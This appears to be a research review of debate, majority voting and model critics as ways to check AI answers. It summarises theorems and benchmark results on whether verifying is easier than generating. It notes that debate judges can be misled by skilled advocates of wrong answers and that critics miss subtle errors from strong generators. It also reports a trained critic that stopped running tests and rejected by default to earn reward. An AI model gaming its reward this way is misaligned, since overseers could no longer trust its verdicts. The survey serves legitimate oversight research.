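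Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover to have a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. For the ten-step proof, ρ is 10, and it rises with every step added. Suppose instead that a claim about a drug depends on whether most studies support it, and two thirds do. A sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to flip to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are.

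An honest prover can lose if it has no sufficiently stable argument. The guarantee against lies doesn't need stability, so the protocol rejects some true claims rather than accept false ones. That is sensible for safety, but the stability requirement excludes much of mathematics, where a proof can depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

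The prover must also be able to answer its own subclaims correctly. The guarantee against lies holds on average over many questions, so a particular answer can still be wrong. The estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's only if each split produces few subclaims, because the bound contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The proof constructs the estimator's strategy using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training will find one.

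An early version of the theorem defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main proof contained an error. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the mistake and corrected the definition, and the July 2026 version includes their fix.

Those three and one of the original authors then designed a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the critic can either show that the other debater's argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or choose a subclaim to pursue. If a debater says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, one bad paper would overturn the majority, so the critic can win by pointing out that sensitivity. If the debater says two thirds support it and the claim is actually false, at least a quarter of the supposedly favourable papers must be misrepresented, so a critic that picks one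 of them at random has at least that chance of catching the lie.

With three levels of such claims, one debate catches the liar with a probability of at least 1 in 64, so repeating it a few hundred times is enough. A full search would cover 99³, or about 970,000, subclaims. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. They also prove that no protocol can be substantially better at settling fragile arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers.

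### Does the judge need an opponent?

If an argument is robust enough that its conclusion would survive a few errors, spot-checking it might be enough, without a debate. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) take roughly this approach in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and they construct protocols in which a single model convinces a verifier that checks only a small sample of the human judgements involved. Their method needs a computation specified in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let the debater break up the claim as the debate proceeds, so neither result replaces the other. Still, the single-model method weakens the case for an opponent in settings where both would work.

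The judge's mistakes are a bigger worry. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct, while real people make mistakes even when a check is simple. This matters more if the debates are used for training. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a little noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately damage what the models learn, and cooperating debaters can sometimes teach more than opposed ones. Only experiments can show how well real judges cope with a skilled advocate for the wrong answer.

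### The round table's different rationale

These guarantees cover formal games with specified judges and optimal play. *TRACE* (2026) notes that they don't extend to ordinary discussion among language models, such as a round table. Du and colleagues had a different reason to expect such discussion to work. They took inspiration from *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky's book about how a mind could arise from many simple parts, and from the way people check their own work. A student who finds the area of a triangle by two methods and gets two different answers knows that something is wrong and rechecks both.

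In a round table, nobody tells any copy to oppose the others. Any disagreement comes from chance differences between the copies' first answers, so a copy that dissents is defending its own answer, even though all the copies share the same training.

The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest, because the model was gpt-3.5-turbo and most of the tests had only 100 questions. When three copies debated for two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 67.0% for a single copy to 81.8%, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 63.9% to 71.1%. On grade-school maths it rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, but a plain majority vote reached 81.0%, and 100 questions are too few to show that debate did better than voting.

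Sometimes the models all started out wrong and still ended up right, which a vote among their first answers can't achieve. In one case, ChatGPT and Google's Bard were asked how long a download would take if it had to restart partway through. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. Given Bard's working, ChatGPT included the time to download the whole file again and correctly answered 160.

Du and colleagues also reported the method's weaknesses. The copies were rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Some debates ended with every copy confidently affirming the same wrong answer. When all the copies gave the same answer at the start, it was very hard to get any of them to change it. Du and colleagues suggested that this difficulty could be used to measure how confident a model is in a fact. But if every copy begins by calling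 the "/safedir" function safe, a round-table debate will contain no disagreement unless someone assigns a copy to object.

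## The case for independent answers and a vote

A round-table debate produces both several answers and a discussion, and either could explain why it beats a single model. Advocates of voting attribute the improvement to having several answers. *Self-consistency* is a majority vote among several answers from the same model. According to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), it raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points when Wang and colleagues introduced it.

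### Why counting works

The argument for voting goes back to a result about majority decisions that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three voters face a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right about 78% of the time. With nine voters, this rises to 90%, and it approaches 100% as more voters join.

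By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when the voters are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

Voting works better on questions with more than two possible answers, because wrong votes can split. Suppose each voter picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Three voters, with ties broken at random, then choose correctly about 45% of the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that the right answer wins almost certainly in a large enough panel as long as it is the most likely single answer. All these results assume independent errors, but real models share some errors, so real panels gain less from voting.

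### A model's belief as a count

According to Choi and colleagues, Smit and colleagues had already found in 2024 that round-table debate did no better than advanced single-model methods and was sensitive to its settings. Choi and colleagues added a mathematical argument for why discussion might add nothing to a vote.

In their model, each copy of a language model has a positive number for every possible answer. Suppose a copy is judging the "/safedir" function and has 3 for "unsafe", which is right, and 2 for "safe". It answers "unsafe" with probability 3/5. (The copy first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution defined by these numbers, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. The overall chance of each answer is still its number divided by the total.) After each round, the copy adds 1 to an answer's number for every copy that gave that answer, including itself.

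With three identical copies, the first exchange can go four ways:

| Copies answering "unsafe" | Probability | Updated numbers | New belief in "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 and 5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 and 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 and 3 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 and 2 | 75% |

Weighting each new belief by its probability gives an average of exactly 60%, where the copies started. A particular debate can move them towards the truth or away from it, but the expected change is zero. Their belief is a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

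To prove this in general, let p be a copy's belief in the right answer, S the sum of its numbers, and n the number of answers it reads. If the copies it reads also have an average belief of p in the right answer, the expected number of right answers is np. The copy's expected new belief is then (Sp + np)/(S + n), which equals p.

The theorem concerns individual copies, but people usually take a vote at the end. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 64.8% of the time. This falls to 64.2% after one exchange, because the copies have all read the same three answers and now tend to be right or wrong together. Within this model, then, the discussion costs money without improving the vote. Choi and colleagues conclude that majority voting does "essentially all the work".

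### When the condition fails

The proof requires each copy's belief to match the average belief of the copies it reads, including itself. This condition holds if identical copies all read one another, or if they are split into separate groups and all read one another within each group. It can fail if some copies read more answers than others.

Choi and colleagues give the example of three copies in a line, where each end copy reads its own answer and the middle copy's, and the middle copy reads all three. Each copy starts with a weight of 1 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one. If only one end copy answers correctly, the beliefs in the right answer become 50% for that copy, 40% for the middle one and 25% for the other end. The average is 38.3%, so the middle copy's belief is expected to fall slightly in the next round. It would be expected to rise if only one end copy answered wrongly,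 so the arrangement does not favour the right answer.

The condition also fails for individual models when their abilities differ. Suppose a strong model gives the right answer a weight of 9 and the wrong one a weight of 1, while two weaker models each give them weights of 6 and 4. After one exchange, the strong model's expected belief in the right answer drops from 90% to 85.4%, and each weaker model's rises from 60% to 62.3%. The average stays at 70%. Choi and colleagues prove that this average belief is a martingale if all the models read one another and their weights have the same total.

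With equal totals, every model is equally easy to sway. If the strong model instead starts with 90 and 10, it has the same belief but holds it more firmly. Its belief then drops only to 89.4%, and the average of the three rises to 71.3%. So debate can help, even when models only count answers, if those most likely to be right are also the hardest to sway.

### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama3.1-8B, two small open models. The table gives accuracy in percent for one copy, for two rounds of debate in which every copy received all the others' answers, and for a vote on the five initial answers.

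| Task | Qwen: one | Qwen: debate | Qwen: vote | Llama: one | Llama: debate | Llama: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| Grade-school maths | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Continuing a passage | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
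| Common sense | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Choosing the better reply | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

The vote scored higher than debate on average, although it used five answers per question and debate used fifteen. Longer debates did even worse. But Qwen's result depended on the two maths tasks. On the other five, debate led by an average of 1.3 points. For Llama, the vote led by 1.4 points on those five.

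In smaller tests with stronger models, voting and debate scored nearly the same. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on grade-school maths with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. Three copies of GPT-4 scored 87.2% on common-sense questions with a vote and 87.9% after one round of debate.

These results support the practical claim better than they support the theorem. Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of individual copies, which should stay level if debate is neutral. It mostly did, but on formal logic Qwen's average fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. On arithmetic, Qwen's average starts at 54%, although a single Qwen copy scored 81%. If the 54% was measured after the first exchange, accuracy fell 27 points during that exchange, which is far from neutral. If it was measured before, the two scores should match, and they don't.

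Small technical choices can also reverse the comparison. Choi and colleagues tested Qwen on grade-school maths. When they used Du and colleagues' method to extract the final answers, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the models to write their final answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

### Debate and voting at equal cost

A fairer test gives both methods the same number of answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared a three-round debate among three copies of a model with a vote on nine separate answers. They used 23 open models, mostly small ones, because the strongest models leave little room for improvement on such benchmarks. On average across four tasks, a single copy scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as the vote,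 since each copy reread the others' answers.

Debate also did no better than voting when teams mixed different models. Across 80 teams of three, debate scored 88.4%, and a vote with the same models in the same proportions scored 89.4%.

Ferreira and colleagues first measured a larger deficit for debate, 1.8 points in one comparison. Some transcripts had exceeded the models' length limits, and the models returned empty answers that counted as wrong. After the researchers raised the limits and reran those cases, the deficit almost disappeared.

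Their transcripts also contradict the idea that debate is neutral. Copies changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. So discussion improved the individual answers, but spending the same budget on more independent answers worked equally well, which means the case for voting can hold even if the martingale claim is false.

Other comparisons at equal compute slightly favor debate. In *MADIAVE* (2025), the task was to infer product attributes that a listing doesn't state. With ten calls to GPT-4o each, debate scored 87.9% and a vote scored 86.7%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* also reports a slight average lead for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

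Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, found a larger lead for debate. Ordinary debate among four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8%, compared with 71.6% for a vote on 20 answers at a matched budget. Most of that 3.2-point lead came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead falls to 0.8 points. With a second model, OLMo-3-7B, debate led by 1.9 points.

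Part of debate's benefit may come from taking a second look at the problem, which a model can do alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with having models of 7 to 8 billion parameters correct their own answers alone. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was no more accurate.

### When a message contains a reason

Choi's update rule treats every message as a vote. Suppose four copies call the "/safedir" function safe, and a fifth calls it unsafe and points to "/safedir_old/passwords.txt". Under the rule, each copy adds 4 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe". But a copy that traces this path through the startswith() test will find that the path passes. That should settle the question however many copies said "safe", but a vote on the first answers can't take the counterexample into account.

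*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds such checking to the model. Each copy counts the answers and also adds some weight based on its own critique of what it has read. Suppose the three copies that began with 3 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe" each add 2 units of critique. If 1.8 of those units go to "unsafe", the expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 66%. If the units are split evenly, the expected belief falls to 58%.

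The break-even point is 1.2 units, or 60% of the critique. In general, expected belief in the right answer rises only if the critique gives that answer a larger share than the copy's existing belief does. Zhao and colleagues derive essentially the same condition. The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. If a copy already gives the right answer 95% of the time, the critique must give that answer a share of more than 95%.

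The martingale theorem is therefore sound, but it assumes away the main reason for holding a debate. Hu and colleagues start from different assumptions and prove that debate can beat the initial vote. As *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains, one of these assumptions is that at least one model begins with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative.

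To test whether models respond to reasons as well as votes, Zhao and colleagues took written reasoning from earlier debates and deleted every stated answer. They showed a model either correct reasoning or wrong reasoning of the same length. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the model favoured the right answer more after reading the correct reasoning. Where the effect was smallest, the odds of the right answer against rival answers were still about seven times higher than after the wrong reasoning.

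This is good evidence that the content of a message matters, but weaker evidence that models can tell good reasons from bad ones, since a model that followed whatever argument it read would produce the same gap.

Even when a model has good judgement, discussion has few chances to improve on a vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vote gets 75 of 100 questions right. On another 10, a minority of copies has the right answer, and on the last 15 none does. If discussion corrects 4 of the 10 and 1 of the 15, it gains 5 questions. It loses that gain if it also changes 5 of the vote's 75 right answers to wrong ones.

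Zhao and colleagues measured these quantities on 300 exam questions, using four slightly altered versions of Qwen3-4B. The initial vote was right on 72.3% of the questions, and at least one version was right on 84.0%. Five rounds of debate and a final judging step raised the score to 76.3%, about a third of the possible gain. With OLMo-3-7B on a set of harder maths problems, at least one team member was again right on some problems that the initial vote got wrong, but every team they tested finished with a lower score than its initial vote.

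### Changing how models debate

Defenders of debate have responded by redesigning the procedure. In the protocol from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, two different models debate only if their first answers differ. Each must support its claims with quotations, which a program checks word for word against the source. Each also looks for weaknesses in its own claims, states its confidence, and tries to supply evidence the other has missed, and then a judge decides.

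The main test was detecting errors in GPT-4's responses, scored by F2, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, the new protocol scored 83.5, an ordinary round table 82.1, and the better model alone 81.0. Voting among repeated answers from the two models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls. The new protocol also beat repeated sampling from either model when both used the same number of tokens.

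That gain at equal compute is real but small, and F2 is a lenient measure. If half the responses contained errors, a checker that flagged every response would score 83. On F1, which weighs precision and recall equally, a single run gave 76.3 for the new protocol and 76.1 for the round table. The result also depends on the partner model. With the weaker Mistral-Small, the pair scored 79.4 on F2, less than GPT-4o-mini alone. On grade-school maths with 16 calls, the protocol scored 90.6%, while repeated answers from one small Qwen model scored 90.8%.

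Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, made two other changes. First, they sampled ten answers and started the debate from five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This makes the right answer more likely to be among the five, but it also discards information that a vote would use. For example, if nine of the ten answers agree, the one that differs goes from a tenth of the answers to a fifth.

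Second, they trained the models to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to take their peers' scores into account. They prove that expected belief in the right answer rises if confident answers are more often right. In the three-copy example above, giving right answers double weight would raise that expected belief from 60% to about 66% in one exchange.

With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B beat a majority vote on all six main benchmarks, by 0.2 to 6.2 points. The confidence scores probably helped, because models with similar training but no reward for accurate confidence did worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But the vote used only the initial answers of untrained models, while the debate ran for five rounds after extra sampling and training. Zhu and colleagues therefore don't show a gain at equal compute. Even a vote on all ten initial answers would have been a fairer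 comparison.

Liu and colleagues trained models more directly for debate by showing them two of their own conflicting solutions and rewarding a correct final answer. Before this training, one round of debate among five copies changed accuracy by −0.6 to +0.8 points relative to a vote on their first answers, averaged over four sets of maths problems. After the better of two versions of the training, the round of debate added 1.7 to 4.9 points.

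This debate used ten answers per question and the vote used five, so the comparison again doesn't hold compute equal. The training also made votes on the models' answers more accurate. On the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition for school students, the largest trained model scored 37.9% after a debate among five copies. A vote on 32 separate answers from the same model, about three times as many as the debate used, scored 43.4%.

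## Is finding a fault easier than producing a right answer?

Voting uses all the available compute to generate more answers. Using compute on a critic instead makes sense only if a model judges answers well enough. Recognising right answers, rejecting wrong ones and locating the fault in a wrong one are separate abilities, and a model can be good at one but not the others. For example, a model that rejected the "/safedir" function because it disliked the variable names would have reached the right verdict, but its reason wouldn't help the programmer.

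The true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) measure the first two abilities. Suppose a generator is right with probability g, and a verifier discards every answer it doesn't accept. Among the answers that remain, the share that is right is

(g × TPR) / (g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)).

This is higher than g whenever TPR and TNR add up to more than 1, the total for a coin flip. So a verifier only has to beat chance to improve the answers, even if it is worse at judging than the generator is at solving. If it barely beats chance, the improvement will be small. The formula leaves out the third ability, because a verdict doesn't show where the fault is.

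### Choosing the better of two answers

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found a way to compare generating, judging and critiquing on one scale. They trained one model to do all three, so that each would draw on the same knowledge. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story.

They first measured the quality of a single answer. Then they had the model write two answers and keep the one it rated less likely to be flawed. Finally, they had it write a critique of each answer, asked people how severe the valid criticisms were, and kept the answer with the less severe ones. If either method produces better results than a single answer, the model's ratings or critiques are helping to select better answers.

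Verdicts and critiques both worked, except with models that couldn't do the task at all. Verdicts worked better for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause holds. The models' ratings therefore reflected differences in quality that didn't appear in their critiques. Critiques worked better for a reading-comprehension test and for adding six-digit numbers. When a model gave 505,579 + 900,050 as 1,505,629, for example, the right critique was that the sixth digit from the end should be 4.

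The comparison between verdicts and critiques slightly favours critiques, because a model can guess which digit is wrong and rely on a person to throw out bad guesses. On realistic tasks, verdicts may also have an unfair advantage. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a careless writer's style and mark the summary down without finding anything wrong in it. For summaries, verdicts led critiques by about as much in large models as in small ones.

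They also tested whether critiques were worth the compute. At roughly equal compute, revising an answer using the best of several critiques did about as well as writing several answers and keeping the best. Revising several times without a critique and keeping the best revision seemed to do better than either. So the models of 2022 could judge their own work to some extent, but written critiques weren't clearly the best use of that ability.

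### Better generators make errors that are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues measured verdicts on a much larger scale. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier, on 12 benchmarks with 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. Each model answered every problem 64 times. The verifiers then judged eight of those answers, four right and four wrong where possible. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by its average pass rate across all the models.

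Verifiers accepted more of the right answers on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Their written reasoning shows that they often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so on a hard problem they might reject a right answer because their own was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained this kind of mistake. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) similarly found that models judged answers significantly better on questions they had answered correctly themselves.

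How often a model rejected wrong answers depended on which model had written them. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong generator that misses a case early tends to reason consistently after that, so the result reads like a correct solution.

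Suppose half of each generator's answers are right and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers. Keeping only the accepted answers raises the weak generator's accuracy from 50% to about 75%, but the strong generator's only to about 53%. Critics are therefore worst at catching errors from the strong generators that people most want to use.

Can a better verifier make up for this? It depends on the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared each verifier's pass rate with its balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR:

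- On problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the verifier's own solving ability.
- On easy problems, solved 80% to 90% of the time, it also rose steadily at first, then steeply once a verifier could solve about 90% of them itself.
- On hard problems, solved 10% to 30% of the time, it hardly rose at all. In maths it levelled off at around 65%.

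When the generator was strong, GPT-4o was not much more useful as a verifier than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors. GPT-4o helped weaker generators much more. On a set of fairly easy maths problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

These models are now old, and most answered without extended reasoning. But Zhou and colleagues found the same effect of generator strength in a smaller test with reasoning models, and later work on proofs suggests the same.

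### Checking proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps as right or wrong, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or depended on an earlier mistake. They labelled 58% of the steps as right.

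Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps a model got right (its solve rate) with the share it labelled correctly (its verification rate). The verification rate was higher on nearly all problems, and they took this as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving.

A model's verification rate can exceed its solve rate more easily than it might seem. If six of a solution's ten steps are right, a model that approves all ten labels six correctly, so its verification rate equals its solve rate without any checking. The verification rate is higher whenever the model rejects more wrong steps than right ones. When most steps in a solution are wrong, even labeling them by coin flip would beat the solve rate on average. The result shows that the models caught some of their own mistakes without raising too many false alarms, but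 it doesn't show that checking was easy for them.

GPT-5, the best verifier, had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% when deciding whether a whole solution was right. This fell to 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step, or 76.7% if it first labelled every step. Many weaker verifiers approved almost everything. Even GPT-5 had more trouble with errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro than with those from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators.

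*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and university-level proofs. Models had to write proofs for 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, and separately judge 888 proofs that experts had annotated. The table shows some of the results, in percent. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the model's explanation also agreed well enough with the experts' account of the error.

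| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

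Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover here, but it accepted more invalid proofs than gpt-oss-120b, which proved a third as many problems. GPT-5.5, by contrast, rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it treated a conventional omission or an equally minor issue as a real error.

On 31 problems that appeared in both tests, models that proved more also tended to reject more invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean that both scores put the models in the same order). They also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, with a correlation of −0.49. These figures are rough because they come from only 11 models and 91 proofs, but they suggest that skill at proving helps a model find errors and doesn't stop it from rejecting valid proofs.

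Kong and colleagues also argue that a model can miss errors it would rarely make. GPT-5.5 seldom left its own proofs incomplete or badly connected, but it often overlooked these faults in other proofs. This is suggestive, but the number it overlooked also depends on how common the faults were in the proofs it read. Those proofs were also unusually hard to judge, because Kong and colleagues favoured ones on which an earlier verifier kept changing its verdict.

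More computation can make a verifier more accurate, but the gain depends on how the computation is used. When Pandit and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b more room to reason, its scores rose considerably. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20b did not meaningfully improve results. If only three of 16 checks catch a subtle error, a majority vote misses it. Kong and colleagues instead ran a specially trained verifier eight times and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight checks. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell by two percentage points.

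Varying the instructions can help too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models missed errors more often than frontier models, by 13.3 points on average. But a search for better prompts produced 12 that together led gpt-oss-120b to detect 137 of 140 reasoning errors. The model was evidently able to find nearly all of them. Someone using all 12 prompts would still have to work out which objections were sound.

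### Models that produce what they cannot judge

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that models may learn to produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human participants did tasks such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article in two ways: writing an answer, and picking the right answer from a list. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them.

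GPT-4's ability to pick the right answer also depended heavily on how obviously wrong the other options were. On one summarising task, it picked the right summary every time when the others were plainly off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Both models also often made mistakes when answering questions about text they had just written.

This evidence bears on the gap only indirectly because it compares models with people. A model that writes better than people but judges worse than they do could still judge better than it writes. The drop to 19% is more worrying for the use of models as critics, since people most need help with subtle errors.

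In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared models' ability to find faults in programs with their ability to solve the same problems. They collected 324 wrong programs from the programming-contest site Codeforces and asked models for a counterexample to each, meaning a valid input on which the program gives the wrong output. OpenAI's o3-mini has a contest rating that suggests it could have solved about 48% of the problems from scratch, but it found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the wrong programs. Even with a correct program to compare against, it reached only 9.3%.

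Sinha and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by prioritizing programs that had passed all of the contest's official tests and removing those that random inputs could break. Human experts had found counterexamples to the remaining programs, but o3-mini could not find one for most of them.

Newer models do far better. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,125 other wrong programs, about half of which had passed the standard tests before another programmer found an input that broke them. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 75.7% of all the programs and 67.1% of that harder half, while the best model broke 81.5% and 77.0%. The programs differ from those used in 2025, so the two results don't give an exact rate of progress, but strong models can clearly find counterexamples now.

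The same tests show that a rejection without a counterexample can be weak evidence that a program is wrong. On a set containing only wrong programs, Qwen3.6-35B without tools rejected about 87% of them but found counterexamples for only 11% to 17%. On a mixture of right and wrong programs, its verdicts were correct only about 65% of the time. The model tended to reject programs, so its high rejection rate on the first set overstates its ability to detect faults.

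Training can encourage the same habit. Deng and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, on a training set in which 85% of the programs were wrong. The model almost stopped running tests, and its accuracy on new programs stayed below 60%. When they then gave most of the reward for working counterexamples, the model's success at finding them rose from 41% to 63%.

Describing the fault can also help a generator more than giving it only a verdict. Deng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b work on the 2026 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics, with at most 50 official submissions per problem. When it revised its programs using only the official judge's feedback, it reached an expected 335 points. With diagnoses from the trained critic, it reached 385, enough for a gold medal. The submission limit didn't count the critic's computation, so the comparison doesn't control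 for total compute.

### A code reviewer on a small budget

Trębacz and colleagues studied OpenAI's code reviewer to measure more directly how much computation it takes to find faults. They argue that writing a correct change to a program often takes a broad search, whereas showing that a change is faulty may take only one good suspicion and a quick check. To test this, they collected serious bugs that an earlier reviewing model had reported and people had confirmed. They then gave a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, different amounts of computation and measured how many of these bugs it found.

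The reviewer found a large share of the bugs even with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used. A bigger budget mostly improved its calibration and reduced its false alarms. This supports using critics as a compute-efficient way to find faults. The generator and the reviewer were the same underlying model, so the reviewer's advantage didn't come from greater general ability.

As the budget shrank, though, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues don't establish why, and suggest only that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. One possible explanation, based on the findings of Zhou and colleagues, is that a strong generator's remaining errors are consistent with the surrounding code, so the reviewer has to reason further to find them. The reviewer may also share the generator's blind spots, or the two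 sets of bugs may have contained different kinds of fault.

The test set is also a serious limit, because it contains only bugs that a similar reviewer had already found. Suppose the earlier model had found half of all serious bugs and the new one finds 80% of those. That establishes only that the new model finds at least 40% of all serious bugs. If it reports something that isn't in the test set, the test can't be used to determine whether that is a real bug or a false alarm.

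### Recognising facts

Stating or checking a fact relies more on memory than on reasoning. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to state each fact, to confirm it, and to reject a false version.

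The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. After further training on unrelated facts, they also lost the ability to state it much faster than the ability to verify it. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training data, the models gave the new answer when asked the question, but often accepted both answers when asked to verify them. The new data included nothing to show that the old answer was now wrong. A critic with this weakness would approve an outdated claim even though the same model would give the current answer if asked directly.

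Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in larger commercial models. When they asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. It accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If it judges one true score and one false one, and its verdicts are independent, it will accept only the true score 70% of the time and only the false one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

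That is useful when the two proposals conflict, but less useful when most of the claims the model checks are true. If 90% of the proposed scores are right, the model's verdicts are correct about 81% of the time, while accepting every score would be correct 90% of the time.

The gap nearly disappears for facts that appear often enough in the training data, such as recent closing values of the S&P 500 stock index. For obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers, models can neither state nor verify the answer. For facts between these extremes, such as basketball scores, more reasoning didn't close the gap, which makes sense, since thinking longer doesn't help a model recall a score it never properly learned.

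### Where the gap is large, small or reversed

The gap in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it is largest when a right answer is hard to find but quick to test. Anyone who found the two prime factors of RSA-2048, for example, could confirm them with one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can serve as a generator by testing one candidate after another, so the gap depends on how much computation the search takes.

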